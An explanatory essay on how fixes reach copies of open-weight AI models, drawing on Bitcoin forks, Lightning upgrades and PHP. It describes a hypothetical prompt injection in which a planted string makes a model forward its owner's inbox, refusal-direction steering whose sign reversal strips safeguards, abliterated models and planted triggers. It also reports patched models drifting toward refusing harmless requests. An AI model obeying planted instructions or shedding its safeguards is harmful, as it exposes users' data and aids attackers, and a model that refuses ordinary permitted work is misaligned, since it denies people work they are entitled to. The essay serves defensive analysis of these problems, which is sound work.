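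Geth's developers gave everyone the same notice of the 2021 flaw. *Episode 40* quotes Péter Szilágyi as saying that they were withholding the details to give "dependent downstream projects time to update". The flaw had a catalogue number from the day of the release, although the GitHub Advisory Database (2021) rates it as only moderately severe. Cryptonewz's *Ethereum Faces Chain Split as Node Operators Fail to Update Geth Hotfix* (2021) reports that the attack three days later also reached Binance Smart Chain and Polygon, two large networks that run modified copies of Geth. Polygon was among the fastest projects that Yi and colleagues studied, releasing all six Ethereum patches within 110 days, but that pace is far too slow to stop an attack that comes after three days.

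Warnings can also travel from a copy to the original. Guido Vranken discovered the 2021 Geth flaw while auditing software for another blockchain, Telos. Bitcoin and Ethereum have each learned of a dangerous flaw from someone who worked on a different project, so their developers have a selfish reason to stay on good terms with the people who copy their code.

A flaw is much easier to keep secret when only one project has it. In *Responsible disclosure in the era of cryptocurrencies*, Cory Fields describes how he privately and anonymously warned Bitcoin Cash's developers in April 2018 about a critical flaw that existed only in their software. They fixed it before he made it public 12 days later.

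### From a release to people's machines

After a copy's developers publish a fix, its users still have to install it. The best recent measurements of this step come from the Lightning Network, Bitcoin's small-payment system. Its nodes announce which features they support, but not which version they run. The feature list changes from release to release, so *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (Kumar, 2026) used it to infer the versions in 814 daily snapshots. Some nodes running one program, Core Lightning, include their version in their public name, so Kumar could check the method against them. It was right for 132 of 136 combinations of node and version.

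Half of the nodes running LND, the most common Lightning program, upgraded within 88 days of a release. Publicly announcing a flaw made little difference. In August 2026 LND's developers disclosed several flaws that they had fixed 446 days earlier. Two months later, 71% of the nodes exposed on the day of the announcement were still running an affected version, only 10% had upgraded, and the rest had gone offline. Of the 12 disclosures Kumar could test, only Core Lightning's in July 2026 clearly sped up upgrades. Most of the people who responded were just one release behind.

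App stores and other services that package the software had much more effect. The three largest waves of LND upgrades, of 262 to 385 nodes each, came about a day after Umbrel, a platform for people who run nodes at home, put a new version in its app store. Umbrel published those versions 19 to 41 days after LND's developers did, but it reached many small operators at once. In August 2026 the BTCPay Server project, which makes a payment program for shops, told its users to update because of a flaw in BTCPay itself. The update also installed a newer LND, and 114 nodes moved to it in a day. At least 48 of them had skipped an earlier release.

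Later that month, Core Lightning's developers asked anyone who couldn't upgrade to take their node offline. Within two days, 23.4% of the nodes on the newest version had disappeared, compared with only 11% of those on older versions. Most of the people who followed the advice had already patched the flaws disclosed in July.

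## What can be repaired in a model after release

Pigeoncoin's developers only had to copy a fix that Bitcoin's developers had already written. A flaw in an AI model often has no faulty line of code to correct. Training sets the model's parameters, and nobody can pick out the ones that make it insult people, for example. Whether a developer can write a fix depends mostly on the kind of flaw.

### Four kinds of flaw

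The easiest flaws to repair are outside the parameters. A chat model receives a conversation as one long piece of text, with markers showing where each speaker starts and stops. A short script called the chat template inserts the markers, and a tokenizer cuts the text into numbered pieces called tokens. If a faulty tokenizer treats the same characters typed by a user as a real marker, the user could type a fake instruction that seems to come from the operator.

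A corrected template or tokenizer is usually a small file. A developer can test it by feeding in a conversation and comparing the output with the correct one. People who make derivatives normally copy these files along with the weights, so they copy the faults too. Some formats store the template inside the weights file, so the owner has to override it or edit that file. The program that loads and runs the weights can also be updated, and one update protects every model a person runs with it, including derivatives whose makers no longer maintain them.

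Unwanted behaviour, such as insults, stereotypes or help with crimes, comes from the model's parameters. A developer can train a small add-on that steers the model away from this behaviour, but can only check the result by trying prompts. If the model passes all 1,000 tests in a set, its failure rate on similar prompts is probably below 0.3%, but it may still fail often on other kinds of prompts.

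A planted trigger is a phrase that makes a model misbehave because someone tampered with its training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) mentions two methods for repairing such a model after release, Mudjacking and Patcher. A developer who knows the trigger can test whether the repair worked. Proving that there are no other triggers is much harder, since even a 10,000-word vocabulary allows a trillion three-word phrases.

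The last kind of flaw is dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into computer systems. A developer can train the model to refuse questions about it, but the knowledge stays in the parameters.

| Flaw | Can a developer write a fix? | Does the fix fit in a small file? | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, tokenizer or serving program | yes | usually | yes, like other software |
| Unwanted behaviour | often | yes | only as a failure rate on test prompts |
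| Planted trigger | yes, once someone finds the trigger | probably | only for known triggers |
| Dangerous knowledge | only a refusal | yes, for the refusal | only whether the model refuses |

### How much of the base model a derivative keeps

A derivative probably starts with the base model's weaknesses, but further training can remove safeguards or add new ones. Researchers who tested repairs had mostly used derivatives they made themselves, but Han and Takahashi tested ones that other people had published on Hugging Face.

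The researchers began with about 2,700 derivatives of four small models and chose well-documented ones from two groups, for a total of 14 models, or "checkpoints". The Llama group had nine: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, the raw model it came from, and seven derivatives. The Qwen group had five: Qwen3-1.7B and four derivatives.

On five benchmarks of harmful requests, the Llama instruct model gave unsafe answers 44.2% of the time on average. The other eight Llama models averaged 49.1%, so most of the weakness was already in the instruct model. The Qwen average was about the same for the base model (36.0%) and its derivatives (35.3%).

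Individual derivatives differed much more. One in the Llama group was 14 points less safe than the instruct model, and another was six points safer. One Qwen derivative was 18 points safer than its base but also 30 points worse at answering harmless requests. Han and Takahashi found that the safety notes on a model's web page poorly predicted its score.

The Llama average slightly overstates the damage from further training. Han and Takahashi counted the raw model as a derivative, although it never had the instruct model's safety training and so couldn't have lost it. Without the raw model, the average loss of safety falls from 4.9 points to 3.1.

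The test may also miss some changes. The sample included an "abliterated" model, whose maker had tried to remove its refusals, yet it scored only 1.9 points lower on safety than the instruct model. Perhaps the removal worked badly, or perhaps the gap was small because Han and Takahashi gave every model the same instruction to refuse unsafe requests. Someone who runs the abliterated model at home would probably leave that instruction out.

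These averages suggest that a weakness in a base model often survives in its derivatives, but a developer with a fix for a particular flaw needs to know which derivatives have that flaw. Yi and colleagues could find unpatched flaws in copies of Bitcoin by comparing lines of code. With AI models, someone has to run each derivative and try the prompts that expose the flaw.

### A prefix that imitates a safer model

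*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair for unwanted behaviour, called a policy patch, that a developer could send out between major releases. To make one, the developer needs a second model that already behaves better, which can come from another company.

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. A policy patch is a prefix of 50 extra vectors placed before the user's text in every conversation. These vectors don't have to match real words, so training can set them to whatever values work best. The patch contains 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, equal to about 0.003% of the model's 7 billion parameters, which don't change. Arif and colleagues' patch file is 4.71 MB, while the full model is about 13 GB.

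At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Ideally, the patched model's probabilities would match those of the safer model. The aim is therefore to find the patch *P* that minimises

E[ KL( p_safe(· | *x*) ‖ p_old(· | *P*, *x*) ) ]

Here *x* is a prompt and E is an average over many prompts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the old model's probabilities are from the safer model's, and is zero when they are the same. Suppose someone asks for help with fraud, and a model can begin its answer only by refusing or complying. The safer model refuses with probability 0.9 and the old model with probability 0.1, which gives a divergence of 1.76. A patch that raises the old model's probability of refusing to 0.8 reduces the divergence to 0.04.

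Companies that rent out access to a model often show only its answers, without the full probabilities. Arif and colleagues therefore approximate the objective in two training stages, both of which change only the patch.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The safer model answers each prompt, and training adjusts the patch to make the old model more likely to give the same answer. Training minimises the sum of −log p_old(*y*ₜ | *P*, *x*, earlier tokens) over every token *y*ₜ in the safer model's answers. The patch starts as the vectors for a written instruction to be safe, which worked better than starting from random numbers.

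The second stage, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt: a good one from the safer model and a bad one from the old model. Training minimises −log σ(β*r*), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β is a setting (0.1 here), and

*r* = log [ p_patched(good) / p_old(good) ] − log [ p_patched(bad) / p_old(bad) ]

If the patch doubles the good answer's probability and halves the bad one's, *r* rises from 0 to 1.39 and the quantity being minimised falls from 0.69 to 0.63. For toxic language, Arif and colleagues kept only pairs in which the good answer scored at most 0.5 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1 and the bad one at least 0.3 higher. The first stage alone produced fluent text that was still almost as toxic as before, while the second alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

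They tested the toxicity patches on prompts known to draw toxic replies, with 25 replies per prompt. The table shows the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic reply:

| Model | Original | Original with a written instruction to be safe | Safer model | Patched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 46.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 35.8% | 45.8% |
| Aya 23 8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 16.7% | 12.5% |

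Two of the patched models did better than the models they imitated, probably because the second stage used the least toxic of the safer model's 25 answers. The Llama models lost less than one percentage point on a general knowledge test after patching, but Aya fell from 49.4% to 44.0%.

The results for harmful requests look even better, but a model that refused everything would have done just as well. Three models had complied with 68 to 70% of 320 harmful requests, and with a patch they complied with none. They also resisted three methods of tricking them into complying, all of which had worked every time on the unpatched versions. Arif and colleagues did not report how often these patched models refused harmless requests. The patched models and the safer models also had identical fluency scores to four decimal places, which suggests that they were giving the same stock refusals.

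Training a patch took about 1.7 GPU hours, compared with roughly 96 for the safer version of Llama 2, so a developer could produce a policy patch within hours of learning about a problem. An ordinary adapter cut toxicity slightly more, by 73% instead of 69%, but it had about 200 times as many parameters and slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the patch.

Adding a second patch is harder than adding the first. Arif and colleagues' experiments on Llama 2 don't support their conclusion that developers can combine patches by placing one after another. The toxicity patch alone left 43% of prompts with a toxic reply. Adding a second patch against gender bias raised the figure to 83%, even though the second patch's training had included examples from the first. Averaging the two patches brought it back to 100%. The best method was to keep training the same patch on both problems, but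 that still left 58%, and 85% once a third problem was added.

A developer who relied on policy patches would have to retrain and retest the whole patch for each new flaw, and might still undo part of an earlier repair. Users of ordinary software, by contrast, expect a new security fix to leave earlier ones in place.

A patch is also trained for a specific model, so each model needs its own training run. Developers can reuse the training examples, since the safer model that supplies them can come from a different family. Llama 2 did better with examples from Aya or Llama 3 than with examples from its own safer version. Arif and colleagues did not test whether a patch made for a base model works on its derivatives.

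### One direction for a whole family

Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter avoids this repetition by making one patch for a base model and attaching it to many derivatives. It needs no training. As a model processes text, it keeps a running vector for each token, and each layer adds something to it. Earlier researchers had found that refusing a request corresponds roughly to one direction in the space of these vectors. Most of them used this discovery to remove refusals. Han and Takahashi strengthen them instead, in four steps:

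1. They give the base model about 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, and record the running vector in each layer just before the model starts to answer.
2. For each layer, they subtract the average vector for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones and scale the difference to length 1. This is the layer's safety direction, *v*.
3. Each layer has two matrices that write to the running vector. For each matrix *W*, they calculate a change ΔW = λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*), where λ sets the strength of the patch.
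4. They save the changes as an adapter, which anyone can add to a derivative of the same base model.

Suppose a matrix would have added a vector with a component of 3 units along the safety direction. With λ set to 0.2, the patched matrix adds a vector with a component of 3.6 units, and the part at right angles to that direction stays the same. This is exact only for the base model, because the saved numbers come from its matrices and a derivative's matrices are slightly different.

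Each change is the product of two vectors, so the file only has to store the vectors. For Llama-3.2-1B, that is about 230,000 numbers, or 0.02% of the model. Finding the directions for a model of this size takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor.

Han and Takahashi tested the adapter on the 14 checkpoints with 15 public benchmarks, 12,538 prompts in all. They used about 60% of the prompts to find the directions and kept the rest for scoring. Five benchmarks measured safety, five measured whether a model would help with cyberattacks, three measured whether it answered harmless requests that merely sound alarming, and two measured general ability. They tried six ways of choosing the directions. These are the average scores out of 100 for the version described above, where higher is better:

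| | Llama instruct model | Llama derivatives | With the patch | Qwen base model | Qwen derivatives | With the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Refusing cyberattacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| General ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
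| Average of the four | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

In the Llama group, the derivatives scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the instruct model. The patch raised their safety score by 8.5 points, making them safer than the instruct model. Their four-part average had fallen by 4.2 points, and the patch recovered 2.3 of those points.

That makes the patch sound more like a restoration than it was. The derivatives had lost the most in general ability, 9.5 points, and the patch restored none of it. The average rose because safety more than recovered. (The ability scores of these small models are so low that they may not mean much.)

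The Qwen results are weaker. The derivatives had not become less safe on average, but they had become much worse at answering harmless requests, and the patch made them slightly worse at this. It recovered 2.8 of the 7.7 points they had lost on the four-part average, again by raising safety, which had not fallen.

A safety score can be misleading by itself. An earlier way of choosing the directions raised the Qwen derivatives' score for refusing cyberattacks by 26.8 points, but their score for answering harmless requests fell from 26.3 to 4.6. These models had come close to refusing everything, so it matters that Arif and colleagues did not test responses to harmless requests.

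Han and Takahashi also tried the patch on ten larger checkpoints, five based on Llama-3.1-8B and five on Qwen3.5-27B, including the base model in each group. The Llama derivatives gained 1.3 points in safety but recovered only 0.6 of the six points they had lost on the four-part average. The Qwen derivatives gained 5.6 points in safety but lost 7.6 in answering harmless requests and 2.5 in general ability, so their average fell slightly. Most people who run a model for serious work would use one at least this large, so these results probably matter more than those for the small models.

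A single patch doesn't help every model in a family. Of the small Llama derivatives, one gained 6.5 points on the average and three lost between one and two. Some of the side effects come from the harmless prompts used to find the directions. When Han and Takahashi used everyday instructions instead, one of the three models that had lost points gained half a point. They also compared the patch with RESTA, an older method that adds a much larger set of changes to the weights. RESTA raised the average of the Llama derivatives by the same 2.3 points. It improved safety less but made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

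These scores are approximate. Three AI models judged each answer by majority vote, and all three agreed only 22% of the time. On some groups of models, using only one of the judges would have turned the safety gain into a loss. In one case, a derivative's answer about malware changed from "accept" to "refusal" although its opening still described malware. The test prompts came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to find the directions, so the patch may do less well on unfamiliar requests. Han and Takahashi did not test it against people who keep rewording a request until it works.

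### When the owner doesn't want the patch

Han and Takahashi designed their patch for a company that downloads someone else's derivative model and offers it to the public. The company wants the model to be safe, and its customers can send messages but can't change the weights. A small patch helps here if the company tests it on the exact model it plans to use. The company also has to know the model's family, because a patch made for Llama won't work on Qwen.

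Neither kind of patch helps if the person with the weights wants the unsafe version. That person can decline to install a patch, or remove it later by deleting a small file. Anyone who has a model's weights can also train its safeguards away.

Publishing a safety direction is risky because reversing its sign makes the patch weaken refusals instead of strengthening them. Han and Takahashi therefore want to review possible misuse before releasing their adapters. Security patches pose a similar problem when they reveal the flaw they fix, but secrecy protects less here. Withholding the file would only stop people who don't know how to find a similar direction themselves, which takes minutes with the base model.

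### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid some of these problems by acting before release. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the model's training text and simulated practice tasks while keeping its general coding skills. The company said it did not want to release weights that pushed the limits of what AI could do in cyberattacks.

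Moonshot measured the effect by training a similar version without the cuts and asking both to exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%, compared with 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but the released version kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3. Much of the skill needed for hacking is probably also needed for ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

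Even this modest reduction has advantages over a patch. Every derivative of K3.1 Pro starts with it, so nobody has to install anything, and users can't undo it by deleting a file. Someone could train the missing skills back in, but they would need suitable data and enough computing power to train a very large model.

Removing data only helps before a developer releases a model. Official evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot has since published K3's weights, so it is too late for data removal to help with that model.

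## Who could get a fix adopted across copies of a model

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in Heron, an imaginary open-weight model that companies use to read email and web pages and act on them. When a page includes a certain string of characters, Heron treats the text after it as an order from its owner, so a stranger's web page could make it forward the owner's inbox. The flaw is partly in the tokenizer, which converts the string into the real marker for an owner's order. It is also in the parameters, because Heron learned in training to obey text that only looks like such an order. The developer corrects the tokenizer in an afternoon and trains a small patch for the parameters within days. By then Heron has thousands of published derivatives and an unknown number of private ones.

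### Whom to tell

In 2018 awemany warned the main developers of two affected currencies with one email to five people. The researcher who finds Heron's flaw can write to its developer, but the companies that host Heron also need to know, and other companies' models may have the same weakness if they were trained on similar data.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI has no dependable way to handle such reports. People who find a flaw may tell only one company, post it on social media, or keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit or a closed account. The paper proposes a standard report form that covers the system and version, the steps to reproduce the flaw, and the people it could harm. Developers would accept reports about all kinds of flaws, not only security bugs, and promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. A coordination centre would pass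 each report to every company whose models might share the flaw.

The promise matters less for an open-weight model because a researcher can test a private copy without an account. The coordination centre matters more, but it would face Szilágyi's objection to a private warning list for Ethereum, that each extra person might leak the secret. Anyone can upload a Heron derivative, so a list open to all derivative authors would be open to attackers. The centre would probably have to warn a few hosts, software makers and well-known derivative makers early, and let everyone else find out when the public does.

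While a flaw is kept secret, people also keep making copies that contain it. In the first seven months of 2026, people published roughly 180 to 210 new derivatives a day of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Software developers often allow 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public. At that rate, another 16,000 to 19,000 Qwen derivatives could appear in that time. If every Qwen model had the flaw, each new derivative might need its own repair.

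### Who holds the copies

By the end of November 2026, Hugging Face had more than 3 million public models, including over 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Most of these models hardly matter to a fix because few people download them. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026) reports that 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads at the end of July.

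Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most popular models took 49.6% of all downloads. Contacting the owners of 200 models is manageable. But in the July figures, 99.2% of downloads went to 1.5% of models, or about 44,000 models. Bitcoin's developers can reach most of the mining power through three pools, while no similarly short list of owners would cover most model downloads.

Download counts are also a poor guide to how much a model is used. Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that they measure file retrievals. One person may download a model once and run it for years, while an automated test fetches another model every hour. The most downloaded model in Friedman's July snapshot was a small one that helps search engines compare sentences and can't hold a conversation. Among chat models like Heron, downloads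 could be more or less concentrated than the totals suggest.

The hub's owner can see more than outsiders. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records back to June 2020, with repeated downloads removed, because the public figures are less precise. Outsiders trace which model came from which mainly by a tag that names the base model, as *The ATOM Report* (2026) did. Heron's developer could use that tag to compile a mailing list of derivative authors in minutes. The list would miss anyone who left out the tag or never published their copy.

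Many of those authors will have moved on to other projects. Interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. This may help in one way, since users who switch to a newer model stop using the flawed one. But an abandoned derivative can stay online for years, and people who find it through a search have no easy way to tell that its maker has stopped reading messages.

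Many independent developers repackage popular models by compressing them to fit smaller machines. Independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. One group of repackagers, Unsloth, is now the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub, behind Alibaba and Google, so many people start from Unsloth's copy of a model instead of the original. If Heron's developer could persuade one such repackager to rebuild its copies, a large share of new derivatives would start with the fix.

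### Gemma, Phi-4 and gpt-oss

Unsloth has already helped to correct several well-known models. In March 2024, weeks after Google released Gemma, Unsloth's founders, Daniel and Michael Han, described eight bugs in the ways people were running it. One program stored token positions with too little precision, so in a long text, positions 8,188 to 8,191 all became 8,192, losing the order of those tokens. Hugging Face corrected this in Transformers, its widely used library for running models. Updating the library applied the correction to Gemma and its derivatives without changing any parameters.

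Microsoft published the weights of Phi-4 in January 2025 with errors in the tokenizer settings and chat template. The settings mixed up the token that ends an answer with other tokens, so a fine-tuned version might never stop writing. Unsloth published corrected copies within days, and Microsoft adopted the corrections in its own files. Derivatives made from the first files kept the errors until their developers copied the corrections.

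The template that came with OpenAI's gpt-oss in August 2025 sometimes formatted conversations differently from OpenAI's own formatting tool. Unsloth corrected its copies, and OpenAI updated the official template. Separately, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the larger gpt-oss model the same mathematics exam through several hosts. The model scored about 93% on most of them but 80% on Microsoft's Azure. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an old version of its serving program, which ignored the customer's setting for how long the model should reason. Azure's customers could not have fixed this themselves, and some may not have noticed it.

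These cases are encouraging for the tokenizer half of Heron's flaw. A few people found the faults, the developers welcomed the corrections, and one change to a shared program could help many derivatives at once. But nobody wanted a chatbot that never stopped writing, and the corrections also made the models work better. A safety patch may instead make a model refuse harmless requests, as Han and Takahashi found.

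A shared program can spread a fault just as widely. Transformers supports more than 750 types of model. On 30 July 2026 its developers switched on a faster calculation method for one of them, T5. *Transformers Model Integration Contracts* (Ziadé, 2026) describes how this also changed a related type, UMT5, and gave it access during training to the answer it was supposed to predict. Nothing crashed, and the bug stayed in the development version for almost two months. If a fix for Heron had a similar side effect on its derivatives, the developers might be just as slow to notice.

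### A safer file format, and the files left behind

The largest coordinated repair so far was to the way people store models. For years most people used pickle, a Python file format. Opening a pickle file can run any code hidden inside it, so a stranger's model could install malware on the machine that loaded it. In 2022 Hugging Face introduced safetensors, a format that stores only a model's numbers and some descriptive text.

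Hugging Face didn't have to persuade every author. It ran a service that converted pickle files and proposed the change to each model's owner, and Transformers began to load the safe file whenever both were present. In January 2025 PyTorch's developers changed the default in their software, which most of these models run on, so that it no longer ran arbitrary instructions from a model file. People who updated their software were better protected even if they had never heard of pickle.

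Conversion had almost no downside for authors, because the model gave the same answers afterwards. Even so, in *PickleBall* (2025), Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer also showed that an attacker could hijack the conversion service and send model owners malicious changes under its trusted name.

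A safe loader works a little like a soft fork, since it rejects dangerous files and still accepts ordinary ones. Unlike a soft fork, it protects only the machine it runs on. A person who runs Heron on a laptop needs to update the program that loads the model. To fix the flaw in the parameters, they also need to install the patch or download a repaired model. The laptop may be offline. Companies with paid staff struggle with this work too. In the survey behind Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 24% of developers named maintenance and updates as a challenge of using open models.

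### Taking a model down

Heron's developer could delete the flawed version and hope that people switch to the new one. Microsoft tried something similar in April 2024, when its researchers withdrew WizardLM-2 about a day after releasing it because they had forgotten to test it for toxic language. Other people had already downloaded the weights and soon uploaded them again, and commercial hosts kept offering the model. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, and users put copies back under another account.

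Hubs have had the same experience. In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on a forum notorious for abuse, but copies continued to circulate elsewhere. In May 2025 the model hub Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, announced a ban on models made to imitate real people and gave uploaders a short time before removal. Users organised on Discord to save the models and moved them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Advance notice, which gives Bitcoin node owners time to upgrade before a rule change, gave these users time to copy the files.

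Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. In July 2026 the site still had more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. There were only about 600 "abliterated" models in 2024, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. (The two counts don't cover exactly the same labels.)

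In early October Hugging Face removed a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same person still offered an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1 and, to users who accepted some conditions, another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards. Models that other people openly promoted for cyberattacks also stayed up. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

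The policy depends on what a model is designed for, which is hard to judge. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, says the result is simply a model that answers questions. A security researcher may want such a model for legitimate tests. But the possible harm is serious. Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request after its safeguards were removed.

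Unclear rules don't explain all of the inconsistency. Journalists at Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual images of real people, which its policy clearly forbids. The company removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. It also deleted models of Xi Jinping singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*.

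A hub could screen Heron's derivatives better by giving each one a page with the odd string and checking whether it obeys. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, describes a prototype the group built in August 2026 that tests apps on Hugging Face in a similar way and picks out those that can undress people in photographs. An unpatched Heron breaks no content rule, so a warning would make more sense than removal. Hugging Face already scans uploads for malware and marks suspicious files.

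Removal can reduce harm even though it can't eliminate a model. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but that giving everyone a model without safeguards is different. A takedown mostly stops people who would have used a model only because it was easy to find. They may be the majority of people who attempt some kinds of misuse, though probably not the most dangerous kinds.

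### What a recall could mean

A government could order a developer to act. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to require a provider to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. The fine for refusing can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products, and not for the models inside them. A withdrawal is any measure aimed at stopping a system from being made available. A recall is any measure aimed at getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. If Heron ran only on its developer's servers, the developer could comply by switching it off. If others have downloaded the weights, the developer can delete the official files, ask hubs and hosts to do the same, publish a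 repaired version and write to known users. These steps might count as a recall even if most copies kept running, because the definition is based on a measure's aim.

The order wouldn't apply to most people who made derivatives. Under guidelines that the Commission published in 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A hobbyist might spend a few hundred euros adapting a model that can cost millions to train, which would fall far below that threshold. The Commission could still ask a hub to remove illegal copies under other laws, but its power over model providers doesn't make the hobbyist responsible for a repair.

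Car recalls also depend on owners bringing their cars in, but a carmaker can usually look up who the owners are. Hugging Face lets developers require people to log in and share contact details before downloading a model, and Meta has used this for Llama. If Heron's developer had required this, it could send a warning to everyone who downloaded the official files. It would still have no contact details for people who got Heron from someone else's upload, and some users would object to being on a register. The threat of a recall may therefore matter most before release, when a developer can still test the model further or decide to keep the weights private.

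### A blockchain beside a family of models

| | Blockchain | Family of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| **What does it cost not to upgrade?** | After a successful hard fork, the owner is left with a coin that few people want | Other people's upgrades cost the owner nothing, and only the flaw itself can hurt |
| **Can others see who has upgraded?** | Partly, from miners' signals and the versions that nodes report, though both can be false | Only on hubs and through tests of hosted models, and private copies are invisible |
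| **Does one version count as the real one?** | Usually, because exchanges and users need a single record | The developer's version has the official name, but every copy works equally well |
| **Do upgraded users protect the rest?** | Often, if the fix is a soft fork and most miners enforce it | Very little, although a host can protect all of its customers |
| **How many actors are enough?** | Sometimes two or three mining pools, but every node's owner if the flaw crashes nodes | A few hosts and software makers can reach many users, but no group can reach them all |
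| **Do some holdouts want the flaw?** | Rarely, except in disputes over whether it is a flaw | Yes, if it provides dangerous help, and no, if it harms the owner |

The fourth row has a partial exception. Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 to plant Heron's odd string on popular websites, and earns $10 from each unpatched copy that reads it. If 1,000 such copies visit, the attacker profits by $9,000. If owners patch 95% of them, the attacker earns only $500 and loses $500 overall. The 50 owners who didn't patch are then safer because the others did. This protection is much weaker than a soft fork's, because it disappears if the attack becomes cheap or one of the 50 has an unusually valuable inbox.

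The last row is reassuring for Heron's flaw, because hardly anyone wants a model that obeys strangers. But if the flaw were a phrase that made Heron explain how to break into a power station, the people who wanted that help would keep their old copies.

### The PHP emergency and ordinary software

Someone might object that most of these rows make an AI model look like ordinary open-source software, and that blockchains are a needlessly exotic comparison. Security researchers used AI models from OpenAI and Google to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, and found two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

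News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI tools would act before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Five days without reported mass attacks don't prove that most owners had installed the fixes, because a careful intruder might have waited or gone unnoticed.

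PHP is the better guide to Heron's flaw in several ways. Each website's owner can install the fix whatever other owners run, and has a strong reason to do so. An unpatched website stays vulnerable even if most others are patched. The temporary restrictions would also work for Heron. A company could stop it from reading outside web pages or sending email until a fix was ready, which would remove most of the danger without changing the model.

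The comparison is weaker for the half of the flaw in the parameters. PHP's developers can test a fix on the same code that millions of websites run, but someone has to test Heron's patch on each derivative separately. Website owners also had no reason to keep PHP's flaws, whereas thousands of people have deliberately published models without safeguards.

Cryptocurrencies copied from Bitcoin are still a useful comparison because each has its own maintainers, who have changed the code and must decide whether to import a fix. But they face that decision because the software was copied, which has little to do with a shared ledger, so the objection is mostly right. Ordinary software is the closer comparison for delivering a fix that owners want. The dispute over Bitcoin's block size is more useful when people disagree about whether something needs fixing.

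### Hubs and hosts as a centre

The other objection is that open-weight models already have a centre. Most people find them through one website, Hugging Face, which the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy in September 2026 for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people use the site, and promised to keep it open to models from every developer.

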